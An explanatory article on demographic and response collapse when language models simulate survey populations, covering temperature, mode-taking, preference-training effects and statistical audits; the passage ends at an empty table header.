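# Demographic collapse in populations simulated by language models

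## What persona simulation is and how it can lose variety

In persona simulation, a language model plays invented people, and an analyst treats their answers as survey data. The description of one such person is a persona, and a set of personas whose answers the analyst studies together is a simulated population. The method is attractive mostly because it is faster and cheaper than surveying real people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares a survey that takes months and costs thousands of dollars with an approximation that takes minutes and a few requests to a model.

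A survey needs people who differ and disagree, and a simulated population can lack either kind of variety. Demographic collapse occurs when the model chooses a trait and gives everyone, or nearly everyone, the same value. For example, it can make every person the same race when the descriptions leave race open. Even if every description specifies a race, the simulated answers can still vary much less than real people's answers, which is called response collapse.

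### From a persona to a table of results

The researcher writes a persona, adds a survey question with its answer options, and sends both to the model, which answers in character. The researcher then repeats the question with other personas, usually in independent calls, which share no context with earlier ones. After collecting a few hundred answers, the researcher tabulates them by group, as a pollster would, to find what share of women and what share of men agreed, for example. This method assumes that each call is one random draw from the range of answers that people fitting the persona would give, as Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) explain in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*.

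A persona can be very short. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an overview of the method, give "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" as an example. A slightly longer invented one might run:

> You are a 40-year-old Hispanic man. You live in Phoenix, work as an electrician and rent your home.

And the same persona with race left open:

> You are a 40-year-old man. You live in Phoenix, work as an electrician and rent your home.

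In the first version, race is a supplied attribute because the researcher wrote it in. In the second, race becomes a filled-in attribute if the task requires the model to come up with one. Sometimes the output shows this directly. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked for a biography and a completed form, which included a field labelled "race" with no hint of what to put there. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) runs both versions for gender, calling them "gender-given" and "gender-assumed". But if the electrician from Phoenix only answers an opinion question, no race appears in the output. The model's associations may still have shaped the answer, but researchers can't identify them from the results.

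Published studies often make it hard to tell which traits the researcher supplied. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of persona experiments, reports that half of the papers it covers mention no sociodemographic attribute in their main text. Gender appears in 25 papers, age in 19, and race or ethnicity in 17.

### Where the method came from and who uses it

Two groups started the practice at about the same time in 2022. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) took participants in large US surveys, chiefly the American National Election Studies, and turned each participant's recorded traits into a first-person backstory ("Racially, I am white. I am male."). OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, continued the text as that person, so every human respondent had one simulated counterpart. Argyle and colleagues called this silicon sampling. The term now covers most uses of a model's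 answers under many personas to replace or supplement a human sample.

Their reasoning fits in one line. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory:

P(V) = Σ_B P(V | B) · P(B)

P(V | B) is how people with a given backstory vote, and P(B) is how common that backstory is. In the original version of silicon sampling, Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 only to estimate P(V | B). They took P(B) from the survey's real respondents because GPT-3 had learned from the internet, whose users are not representative of American voters. A researcher who leaves race unspecified lets the model determine part of P(B), which removes the correction the method was designed to make.

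*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) re-ran classic experiments, including a version of Stanley Milgram's study of obedience to authority. Each simulated participant was little more than a title and a surname. For example, the model judged whether a sentence was grammatical as Ms. Olson, then judged it again under another name. The surnames introduced some racial variety without any mention of race. With the more recent models, three of the four experiments reproduced the known human result. The fourth asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. Real people's answers would have varied widely, but most of the simulated participants in some newer models gave exactly the right figure. Aher and colleagues called this a hyper-accuracy distortion, and it is also an early case of response collapse.

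The method has since spread well beyond these experiments. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) describes how the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, built "digital twins" of its panel members in 2026. Pew gave a model each member's demographic profile and earlier answers, then had it fill out further surveys in that member's place. Startups and market-research companies also sell synthetic panels based on data from real respondents. According to Chen and colleagues, product teams consult synthetic users to decide which features to build first, marketers test messages on them, and policy analysts use them to gauge public reaction. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) applies the technique to a national opinion survey in Singapore. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports thousands of downloads of a public dataset for building twins,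 which contains answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions.

In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) simulated a published survey about recruitment advertisements for clinical trials, conducted in a community with documented distrust of medical institutions. The simulated respondents reproduced the overall effect of trust on ratings of the advertisements, but not the survey's central finding that the best advertising theme depends on how much a person trusts the healthcare system.

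These users don't all run the same risk. A twin built from a panel member's full record has its race supplied, so demographic collapse can hardly affect it, though response collapse can. A designer who asks a model for ten typical users of a banking app runs a greater risk of demographic collapse, because the model has to fill in almost all of their demographic details.

### How a model picks its words

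At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on all the preceding text. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". A persona is earlier text that shifts the probabilities of later words in the same way.

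Temperature, written T, is a setting that reshapes the list before the draw. If p_i is the model's original probability for word i, the adjusted probability is

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all candidate words and makes the new probabilities add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, the exponent exceeds 1 and the gaps widen. Take a word half as probable as the leader: at T = 0.5 it is a quarter as probable, and at T = 0.1 about a thousandth. As T approaches zero, every word behind the leader loses its whole share. Setting T to exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software treats that setting as a rule to take the most probable word every time. This is greedy decoding.

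Suppose a model is filling in the race field of a form from a list of four labels. The starting probabilities below are invented, and the rest are calculated from them using the formula.

| Temperature | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 41.8% | 24.2% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.7 | 73.3% | 15.3% | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
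| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the text before that field did not change the listed probabilities, a thousand personas sampled at T = 1 would include about 400 who are not White. At T = 0.2 there would be about four, and at T = 0 there would be none, even though the model gave the other labels a combined probability of 40 per cent.

Researchers choose low temperatures anyway so that reruns give the same result and a program can parse the output. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists one earlier study that used 0.0 for deterministic output and another that used 0.2 for consistency, while most survey simulations use 0.7 as a compromise between reproducibility and variety. High temperatures can produce erratic text, including answers that match none of the options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses 0.9, partly to limit such invalid responses. A low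 temperature is sensible for extracting dates from invoices, but in a survey the spread of answers is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

Raising the temperature often doesn't restore variety. Jang and colleagues tested 100 pairs of persona and question on OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. In 57 per cent of the pairs, all 50 answers were identical. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* likewise found that Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, gave too narrow a range of answers under persona prompts even at high temperatures. Temperature can only flatten or sharpen the model's probabilities for the next word, and sometimes nearly all the probability is already on one word.

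### Two ways to lose variety

Five invented personas are enough to show demographic collapse. The researcher specified each persona's age and job but not its race, and asked each one to rate its trust in local government on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Age and job (supplied) | Race (filled in) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 24, barista | White | 2 |
| 37, nurse | White | 4 |
| 45, electrician | White | 3 |
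| 58, accountant | White | 5 |
| 71, retired teacher | White | 1 |

The answers look healthy. An analyst who examined only that column would find nothing wrong, and would then discover that the data contain no racial groups to compare. With response collapse the fault moves to the other column:

| Age and job (supplied) | Race (supplied) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 24, barista | Black | 3 |
| 37, nurse | Hispanic | 3 |
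| 45, electrician | White | 3 |
| 58, accountant | Asian | 4 |
| 71, retired teacher | White | 3 |

Both patterns appear in real output at close to this strength. Amidei and colleagues generated populations of 826 personas with each of five models. White people made up 100 per cent of the personas from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, 99 per cent from GPT-4o and 62 per cent from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made most of the rest Asian and none Black. All of these models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Which value dominates also depends on the prompt. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models for profiles of US workers in 41 occupations, leaving ethnicity open. The models underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points on average and portrayed housekeepers as almost entirely Hispanic.

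Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported an example of response collapse in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They wrote 1,144 personas from combinations of 26 traits, including age, country, politics and hobbies, and gave them a standard personality questionnaire with a five-point scale. With CoSER-Llama-8B, a model further trained for role-play, 83.7 per cent of all answers were the middle option. Yet on questions about moral dilemmas, the same model used the scale more widely than any other model tested. A simulated population that looks varied on one questionnaire may therefore be nearly uniform on another.

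Writing a realistic mix of races into the personas prevents the first fault, demographic collapse, because the model no longer chooses their races. But the personas may still agree with one another too much, which is the second fault.

### Marginal and joint distributions

Demographic collapse can also hide inside a population whose totals are correct. The marginal distribution of a trait is how common each of its values is, taken by itself: what share of people are Hispanic, or what share are engineers. The joint distribution is how common each combination is, such as Hispanic engineers. Here are 100 real workers and 100 simulated ones, again with invented numbers:

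| | Real: Hispanic | Real: White | Simulated: Hispanic | Simulated: White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeepers | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Engineers | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The two populations have the same marginal distribution of race, shown in the bottom row, and the same marginal distribution of occupation, with 50 workers in each job. Their joint distributions are very different. Among real housekeepers 60 per cent are Hispanic, and among simulated ones all of them are, so race has collapsed completely within each simulated job even though the overall balance is correct. The housekeepers in the study by van der Linden and colleagues come close to this. Marginals can't reveal the collapse because many joint distributions share the same marginals. For example, a population with 25 people in each of the four cells would also have these totals.

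The same distinction applies when one of the two variables is an answer. A simulation can match the national share of people who trust the banks and still misrepresent how that trust divides between liberals and conservatives, which matters to anyone comparing groups. The fourth criterion in Argyle and colleagues' original standard for a usable model, pattern correspondence, requires the relationships among ideas, demographics and behaviour in the simulated data to match those in comparable human data.

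## Why every simulated person can come out with the same race

A simulated population can come out all one race even if the model has learned the real proportions exactly. The cause is then how the software picks a word, and changing a setting fixes it. But a model may also put nearly all its probability on one race before the software picks a word, and then changing that setting helps much less.

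### Taking the mode instead of drawing a sample

Suppose a census finds that a country's adults are 60 per cent White, 19 per cent Hispanic, 13 per cent Black and 8 per cent Asian, and that a model, given a description that leaves race open, assigns exactly these probabilities to the four labels. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable label, so every persona is White.

Low temperatures above zero do nearly the same thing. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent 1/T in the temperature formula is 2, so the software squares each probability:

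0.60² = 0.3600, 0.19² = 0.0361, 0.13² = 0.0169, 0.08² = 0.0064

These four values add up to 0.4194. Dividing each by that total gives shares of about 86, 9, 4 and 1.5 per cent. At a temperature of 0.2, the White share reaches 99.6 per cent, or about 996 of 1,000 personas.

Always choosing the most common race (the mode) is the best way to guess each person's race, but it does not reproduce the mix of races in a population. For a randomly chosen adult, answering "White" would be right 60 per cent of the time, while guessing at random in the census proportions would be right only 42 per cent of the time. A system that aims to be right about each person as often as possible will therefore produce a population in which everybody is White.

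Real personas also include ages, jobs and places, which shift the probabilities from one description to the next. If d stands for a description and r for a race, the two policies give these population shares:

share of r when drawing = Σ_d P(d) · P(r | d)

share of r when taking the mode = Σ_d P(d) · [r is the most probable race given d]

The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If the model's probabilities are right for every description, drawing each person's race from them reproduces the census. Under the mode, a race appears only for descriptions where it is the most probable one. A group that makes up 8 per cent of the country may not be the most probable race for any description, in which case it disappears from the simulated population. The mode can also overrepresent a group. A slim Hispanic majority among housekeepers is enough to make every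 simulated housekeeper Hispanic, as in the earlier example.

### Calls that cannot balance one another

When a model generates each profile in an independent call, it has no record of the other profiles, so it can't correct for a race that keeps recurring. A person writing a thousand profiles by hand would probably notice the problem after forty White people in a row.

Independent draws can produce the right racial mix. If the probabilities are right and the temperature is 1, a thousand draws will give about 600 White personas, usually within 30 or so. But if the probabilities are skewed, every call repeats the skew, and later calls don't compensate for it.

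Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, measured how much a model's answers change when it can see its earlier ones. They asked a model the same question 30 times in separate calls, then 30 times in one conversation where the earlier answers stayed visible. Their 36 questions included a request to choose at random among "Caucasian, African, Hispanic, Asian". Across the four-option questions that asked for a random choice, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer in 77 per cent of separate calls on average. Within one conversation, that answer's share fell to 29 per cent, close to the 25 per cent an even split would give.

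An even split was appropriate for those questions, but it would give 250 Asian people per thousand across four races, while the example census has 80. The effect was also weaker for questions that called for a preference or a description, where the favourite answer's share fell only from 89 to 68 per cent. Still, the experiment shows that some of the repetition comes from separating the calls, since the same model gave varied answers when the conversation included its earlier ones.

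### When one race already holds most of the probability

If nearly every persona still has the same race at a temperature of 1, the cause is the model's own probabilities, as it was for the identical answers that Jang and colleagues got from GPT-4o. Audits of the race that models fill in suggest the same cause for some models. Amidei and colleagues, for example, repeatedly got almost no Latino personas from two Llama models. But in one of the four models that van der Linden and colleagues tested, race varied within occupations nearly as much as it does in US labour data.

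One proposed reason is that writers often omit traits they expect readers to assume. A US news story may describe one man as "a Black electrician" and another, who is White, as just "an electrician". A model trained on enough text like this could learn to associate "electrician" with White people when no race is given, through the names, places and habits that surround the word.

The argument is plausible, but the same habit also leads writers to put "Black" before "electrician" more often than "White", relative to the number of people each word describes. That should make a model more likely to write "Black" when it does mention race. Which effect is stronger may depend on the task, such as writing a biography or completing a form.

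There is little direct evidence on the cause. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) examined how models describe themselves when playing people of different groups. Descriptions from Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas varied less in meaning and contained more marked words, which are words that set one group's texts apart from the others'. This fits the idea that models write about some identities as departures from a default. But the researchers had supplied those identities, so the result doesn't show which race a model would choose on its own.

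### How a preference for typical text sharpens the probabilities

A second stage of training may concentrate the probabilities further. Developers first train a base model to predict text. They then fine-tune it on example answers, and usually train it on preferences after that. Raters compare pairs of responses, and the training makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. When the raters are human, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

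Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour text that is familiar and predictable, even when it is no more correct. They call this typicality bias, and they blame it for mode collapse, in which a model keeps returning the same few responses although many others would do. Their argument starts from a simple model of the score that a response y to a prompt x receives:

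r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the base model, and ε(x) is noise that doesn't depend on the response. The number α measures how much raters reward typicality. Training then looks for the probabilities π that make the average score as high as possible, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. That problem has a known solution:

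π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Putting the first formula into the second turns the typicality term into an extra power of π_ref, and the noise cancels out:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several responses are equally useful, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref^γ. This has the same form as the temperature formula, with γ in place of 1/T. The race field on an invented person's form is a natural example, since no label is more correct than another.

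In the census example, if the base model has the proportions right and α equals β, then γ is 2 and the trained model would give shares of 86, 9, 4 and 1.5 per cent at a temperature of 1. If α is four times β, then γ is 5 and the White share would be 99.6 per cent, so the output would look as if the researcher had set a very low temperature.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured typicality with two base models. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero. The odds of a response getting the higher helpfulness rating were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high when it was more typical than the other by one standard deviation of the typicality differences.

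They also checked 2,500 pairs of responses from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred response was the more typical one 54 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. One of these datasets, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by GPT-4, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters.

This is good evidence that preference data favor typical text, but weaker evidence about why. Clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful, and matching on correctness doesn't rule that out. The four additional datasets had no such matching. The tests also concern an assistant's answers, so they don't give a value of γ for a race field.

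*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that maximising expected reward itself causes collapse. Expected reward is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward. If four answers earn the same reward, giving all the probability to one of them yields the same expected reward as dividing it among the four, so maximising expected reward does not favour varied answers. On this account, training could narrow a model's answers even if raters did not prefer typical text.

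### Losses before preference training

A model can lose much of its variety before it is trained on raters' preferences. The developers of Tulu 3 published a copy of the model after each training stage. Zhang and colleagues asked successive versions to continue poems and scored how much the results differed in meaning. The score was 45.4 per cent for the base model, 20.8 per cent after fine-tuning on example answers and 10.8 per cent after preference training.

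*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows two versions of another open model, Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct, through the same kinds of stages. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with examples from a wider range of sources. The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

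| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Think and Instruct ended with about the same variety, but Think lost nearly all of its variety at the first step, while Instruct lost a large part during preference training. Versions that skipped the first two stages and used only reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of their variety but were much less accurate. Think probably lost its variety early because its examples came from a narrow source. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, Think's variety fell by 78 per cent.

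Other results suggest that collapse is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too low or too high. Prompt format can also affect variety. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers separating a user's message from the model's reply reduce variety in open-ended writing, even at high temperatures.

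### Simulated people before and after preference training

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) is closer to the problem of simulating people than studies of poems and reasoning problems, because it compares models with human participants. It tested five pairs of small open models with 7 billion parameters each. In each pair, one model had gone through preference training, or an extra round of it, that the other had not. The researchers built populations with personas that gave race, gender, home town, age and occupation, and also tried higher temperatures, unrelated text and scrambled text.

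In one task, 150 simulated participants each named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, and did so twice. If everyone shares the same vague idea of the colour of "obligation", one person's two answers differ as much as two people's answers do, but they differ less if people hold different, stable ideas. The score measures how much more answers differ between people than within one person, and it was 15.82 for human participants.

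No model came close to the human score, with or without preference training. In a regression across the models, preference training lowered the score by 0.495. That effect is statistically clear but small next to the human score, so undoing preference training wouldn't bring these populations up to human variety. The Gemma pair was an exception when the researchers raised the temperature, as its preference-trained model did not score lower than the other.

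The other task asked which of two things was more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. From the answers, Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each word. For people, it averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for US politicians. Preference training lowered the models' probability by 0.079, and only a few models without that training reached the human level. The models mostly did not disagree more about politicians than about animals.

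These results support the claim that preference training reduces variety, but they have limits. The models are small and several generations old, and the researchers left two of them out of the colour task because they gave too many invalid answers. Four of the five pairs used preferences generated by AI systems, so human raters' tastes can have had only an indirect effect in those pairs. The personas specified race, so the study measured response collapse, a loss of variety in the answers. Applying the results to cases where the model fills in race requires assuming that the same training also narrows its choice of demographic label.

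### Narrow answers from a method that is not a language model

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, complicate the argument that training is to blame. They used a 2024 election survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan. For each respondent, they gave a language model five demographic traits and 28 of the person's answers, then asked it to predict 14 others. They did the same with a random forest, a statistical method that combines the predictions of many decision trees and has no language training.

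They then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers, and a lower ratio means they vary too little. They also tested versions of the three language models with the safety training removed.

| Method | Exact answers | Spread ratio | Spread ratio without safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 | – |
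| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 | – |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The random forest was the most accurate method, but its answers varied less than those of two of the language models. It returns its best guess for each person, which is a mode rather than a sample, as described above. When the available information does little to predict an answer, the best guess for most people is the most common answer. For the same reason, logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, kept 38 per cent of the real spread when given only demographic traits.

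That low figure matters for persona simulation, because many personas contain only demographic traits. The language models here had much more information. Besides the 28 answers, the prompt included how the whole population had answered each question, which probably helped them produce a realistic spread.

Removing safety training made gpt-oss's answers more varied, Gemma3's less varied, and Qwen3.5's somewhat less varied, so safety training doesn't always suppress variety. This doesn't contradict Murthy and colleagues, because the two studies changed different things. Ku and colleagues deleted a direction in the models' internal activity that is linked to refusing requests. That leaves most of the effects of preference training in place, including any learned preference for typical text.

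### What should happen when the temperature rises

Raising the temperature helps a researcher tell these causes apart, because the results should differ depending on the cause. The table shows the expected number of White personas per thousand in the census example. The columns differ only in γ, the amount of sharpening during training.

| Temperature | No sharpening (γ = 1) | Some (γ = 2) | Strong (γ = 5) |
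|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 996 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 858 | 988 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 600 | 858 | 996 |
| 2 | 418 | 600 | 922 |

If taking the mode is the only fault, the number of White people falls steeply as the temperature rises and matches the census figure at a temperature of 1. At 2, the population has too few White people. A researcher who sees 996 White people at 0.2 and about 600 at 1 therefore doesn't need to look for deeper causes.

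If training has sharpened the probabilities, the simulated population is still too uniform at a temperature of 1. In theory, a temperature equal to γ reverses the sharpening, but nobody outside the laboratory knows γ, and the correction is exact only for one-word answers. A high temperature also makes unlikely words more probable throughout the response. Murthy and colleagues dropped some high-temperature conditions because too many answers were invalid.

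Vo and colleagues' results for random digits seem to show this kind of concentration. When asked for a random digit at temperature zero, GPT-4o answered 7 every time. At temperature 1.5, it still answered 7 in about 40 per cent of calls, four times the 10 per cent expected if all digits were equally likely. The higher temperature made each answer more random, but the calls were independent, so the 7s returned in other calls could not make another 7 less likely.

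A skew that comes from the training text can also show in the order of the groups, with the wrong one ahead. Temperature changes the gaps between probabilities but never their order. If a model rates Asian above Black for a description where the census has the reverse, that order will hold at every temperature, and raising the temperature will only bring the two shares closer together.

When the description contains too little information, raising the temperature to 1 can restore the spread of answers if the model's probabilities are right. But this makes each answer partly random, so the same persona may answer differently when asked again. In Murthy and colleagues' colour task, which scores only stable differences between people, changing the temperature had about a third as much effect as changing the text before the question.

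## Testing which identities a model fills in

A researcher can audit which race a model gives people when the persona doesn't specify one by generating many personas, counting the races, and comparing the counts with a real population. Misleading results usually come from design choices, such as requesting all the people at once or comparing them with the wrong population, rather than from the arithmetic.

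Published audits mostly find less racial variety in the identities models fill in than in real populations. The dominant race differs between audits and can be White, Hispanic, Black or Asian, depending on the model and the rest of the prompt.

### Making the calls

The audit should use the same prompt as the planned simulation, with a field for race added to the output if there isn't one already. A good example is the prompt used by van der Linden and colleagues, which consisted of "Generate a profile for:", an occupation, and "in the United States". The model returned a record with seven fields, including ethnicity. They did not ask the model for balance. Asking for "a realistic mix of people" would test something other than which identities the model fills in by default.

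Each persona needs a separate call, because a model with its earlier profiles in context tends to spread its choices across groups. *AI and inclusion in simulation education and leadership* instead had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude fill tables with simulation-based training instructors from a range of countries, which kept earlier profiles in context. ChatGPT's 850 instructors were 29 per cent White, 25 per cent Asian, 24 per cent Black and 21 per cent Hispanic. A simulation that makes one call per persona would probably not reproduce that nearly even split.

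*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) compared the two methods using numbers instead of people. The researchers asked 11 models for 1,000 random values from each of 15 probability distributions, either in one response or in 1,000 separate calls, at a temperature of 1. In one response, the median model passed a statistical test for one of the 15 distributions. In separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed for none. Models are therefore inaccurate with either method, but asking for everyone at once makes a model look better than it will be in use.

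An audit with more calls can detect rarer groups. If a group never appears in n independent calls, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its true share is about 3/n, which is 1.2 per cent after 250 calls and 0.3 per cent after 1,000.

The researcher then repeats the whole set at several temperatures, including the one planned for the simulation. This helps to distinguish a model that just picks the most likely identity from one whose probabilities are skewed. At temperature zero, sending the same prompt 1,000 times yields practically one observation, so each call at that setting needs a different description, such as one of 1,000 combinations of age, sex and town.

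Many builders will supply age, sex and place, leave race open, and set the temperature near zero. The main published audits don't cover this case. The temperature formula predicts near-total collapse there, but builders have to measure it themselves. Van der Linden and colleagues used each provider's default temperature and listed temperature tests as future work. They also noted that providers had since retired some of the audited model versions, which is a good reason to record the exact version and date.

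### Sorting the answers into categories

Models write race as free text, so researchers have to group the labels. Amidei and colleagues counted "white", "caucasian" and "white/caucasian" as White, and put "hispanic", "latino" and their variants in one category. They put every label that was ambiguous or outside their four named groups into "Other". This is reasonable if the researcher fixes the scheme before counting and keeps the original labels, because "Other" can hold most of the population.

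Missing race labels need their own category. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* tested seven open models on synthetic health records and compared the records with the US population of 2020. The share of White patients was 20 percentage points too low in records from the smallest model, Qwen-1.8B, but 32 per cent of its records gave no race, which is enough to account for the whole shortfall.

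Some simulations produce names but no race. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and a small GPT-4 model for 250 UK patients each and estimated ethnicity from the names. Their software used census records to calculate how often people with a given name reported each of 11 ethnic groups. The software failed on the GPT-4 model's patients because the 250 of them shared only nine full names; 186 were called John and 211 had the surname Smith.

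Names are also a poor guide to ethnicity for some groups. Many Black Caribbean people in Britain have English first names and surnames, so software that infers ethnicity from names will tend to classify them as White British. Adding a race field avoids the problem but may change what the model writes in the other fields.

### Top share and entropy

The top share is the proportion of personas with the most common value. If 900 of 1,000 personas are White, the top share is 90 per cent. It is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the other 100 are split among the remaining values.

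Entropy takes every category into account. If p_k is the proportion of personas in category k, then

H = −Σ_k p_k · log₂ p_k

An empty category adds nothing to H. With four categories, H ranges from 0, when everyone is in the same category, to 2, when each category holds a quarter of the people. The table applies both measures to two invented populations and to the earlier census example, scaled to 1,000 people.

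| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian | Top share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 600 | 190 | 130 | 80 | 60% | 1.57 |
| Population A | 900 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 90% | 0.60 |
| Population B | 190 | 130 | 80 | 600 | 60% | 1.57 |

For population A, the four terms are 0.14, 0.24, 0.07 and 0.15, which add up to an H of 0.60. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy, which is more intuitive than H itself. This number is about 3 for the census and 1.5 for population A.

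Both figures are hard to interpret without the benchmark's own values for comparison. For example, the maximum of 2 is the wrong target for a country that is 60 per cent White. Both measures also need to be calculated separately for each kind of persona, because good overall figures can hide a complete collapse within each job, as in the earlier example of housekeepers and engineers.

Population B has the same top share and entropy as the census, but most of its people are Asian. These measures can detect a loss of variety, but not whether each group has the right share.

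### Comparing the counts with a benchmark population

The chi-square goodness-of-fit test catches population B. For each category, the researcher takes the observed count O and the count E that the benchmark would lead one to expect, then calculates

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

For population A, the White term is (900 − 600)² / 600 = 150. The other three are about 89, 111 and 31, for a total of 381. If the model were drawing from the census proportions, a total above 7.8 would occur less than 5 per cent of the time with four categories. The total for population B is about 3,700, nearly all of it from the surplus of Asian people.

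The separate terms of the χ² sum are often more useful than the total, as Veenhuizen and O'Malley's results for GPT-3.5 illustrate. The software classified 74.4 per cent of the patients as White British, exactly the share in the 2021 census of England and Wales, so the model would have passed a check on the largest share alone. But the χ² value was 42, well above 18.3, the 5 per cent critical value for 11 categories. About 32 of those 42 points, calculated from the published counts, come from the seven Asian and Black categories, where 32 patients would be expected from the census and the model produced none.

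Five of the 11 categories had expected counts below five, which makes the test less reliable. The usual remedy is to merge small categories, but that wouldn't make this population match the census, because a combined Asian and Black category would still be empty. The choice of benchmark is a larger concern, because the census covers all residents, while people who see doctors are older on average. The ages would have matched a benchmark of patients even less closely, though, since neither model produced anyone under 25 or over 56. The methods section doesn't report the sampling temperature.

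The χ² test assumes independent draws, so its p-value doesn't apply to personas generated together in one table or at temperature zero. It also becomes too sensitive in very large populations. If a model's share of White people is one percentage point too high and its share of Hispanic people is one point too low, χ² is 0.7 with 1,000 personas, which is not significant, but about 690 with a million.

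A measure of size that doesn't grow with the number of personas solves this. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions:

TVD = ½ · Σ_k |q_k − p_k|

Here q_k is the simulated proportion and p_k is the benchmark proportion. For population A the distance is 0.30, or 30 percentage points, and no group formed by combining the categories can differ from its benchmark proportion by more than that. Some distance will arise by chance, and a researcher can estimate how much by repeatedly drawing populations of the same size from the benchmark and averaging their distances from it. For 1,000 draws from the census example, the average is about two percentage points.

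Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, used this distance to check a million Korean personas released by NVIDIA. They compared the personas' mix of sex, age and province with several official sources. The distance was 1.81 points against the April 2026 resident register and 0.56 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Unlike the census, the register includes citizens who live abroad, and the two sources have different dates. The distance for the same personas can therefore differ threefold depending on which official source is used. A statistical program had assigned these traits, so the result isn't evidence about what language models fill in.

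A gap of one point matters when a correction has almost worked, but not when a model makes everybody White. *Missing the Margins* (2025), a review of 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups, found that more than a third never define the population their findings apply to.

### The same questionnaires, five different populations

Amidei and colleagues had each of their five models generate a population ten times from the same 826 personality questionnaires, which GPT-4o had filled in earlier. They report the temperature used for filling in the questionnaires, but not for generating the personas. The table gives averages over the ten runs and the entropy calculated from those averages. With five categories, the highest possible entropy is 2.32.

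| Model | White | Next most common race | Entropy of race | Most common gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
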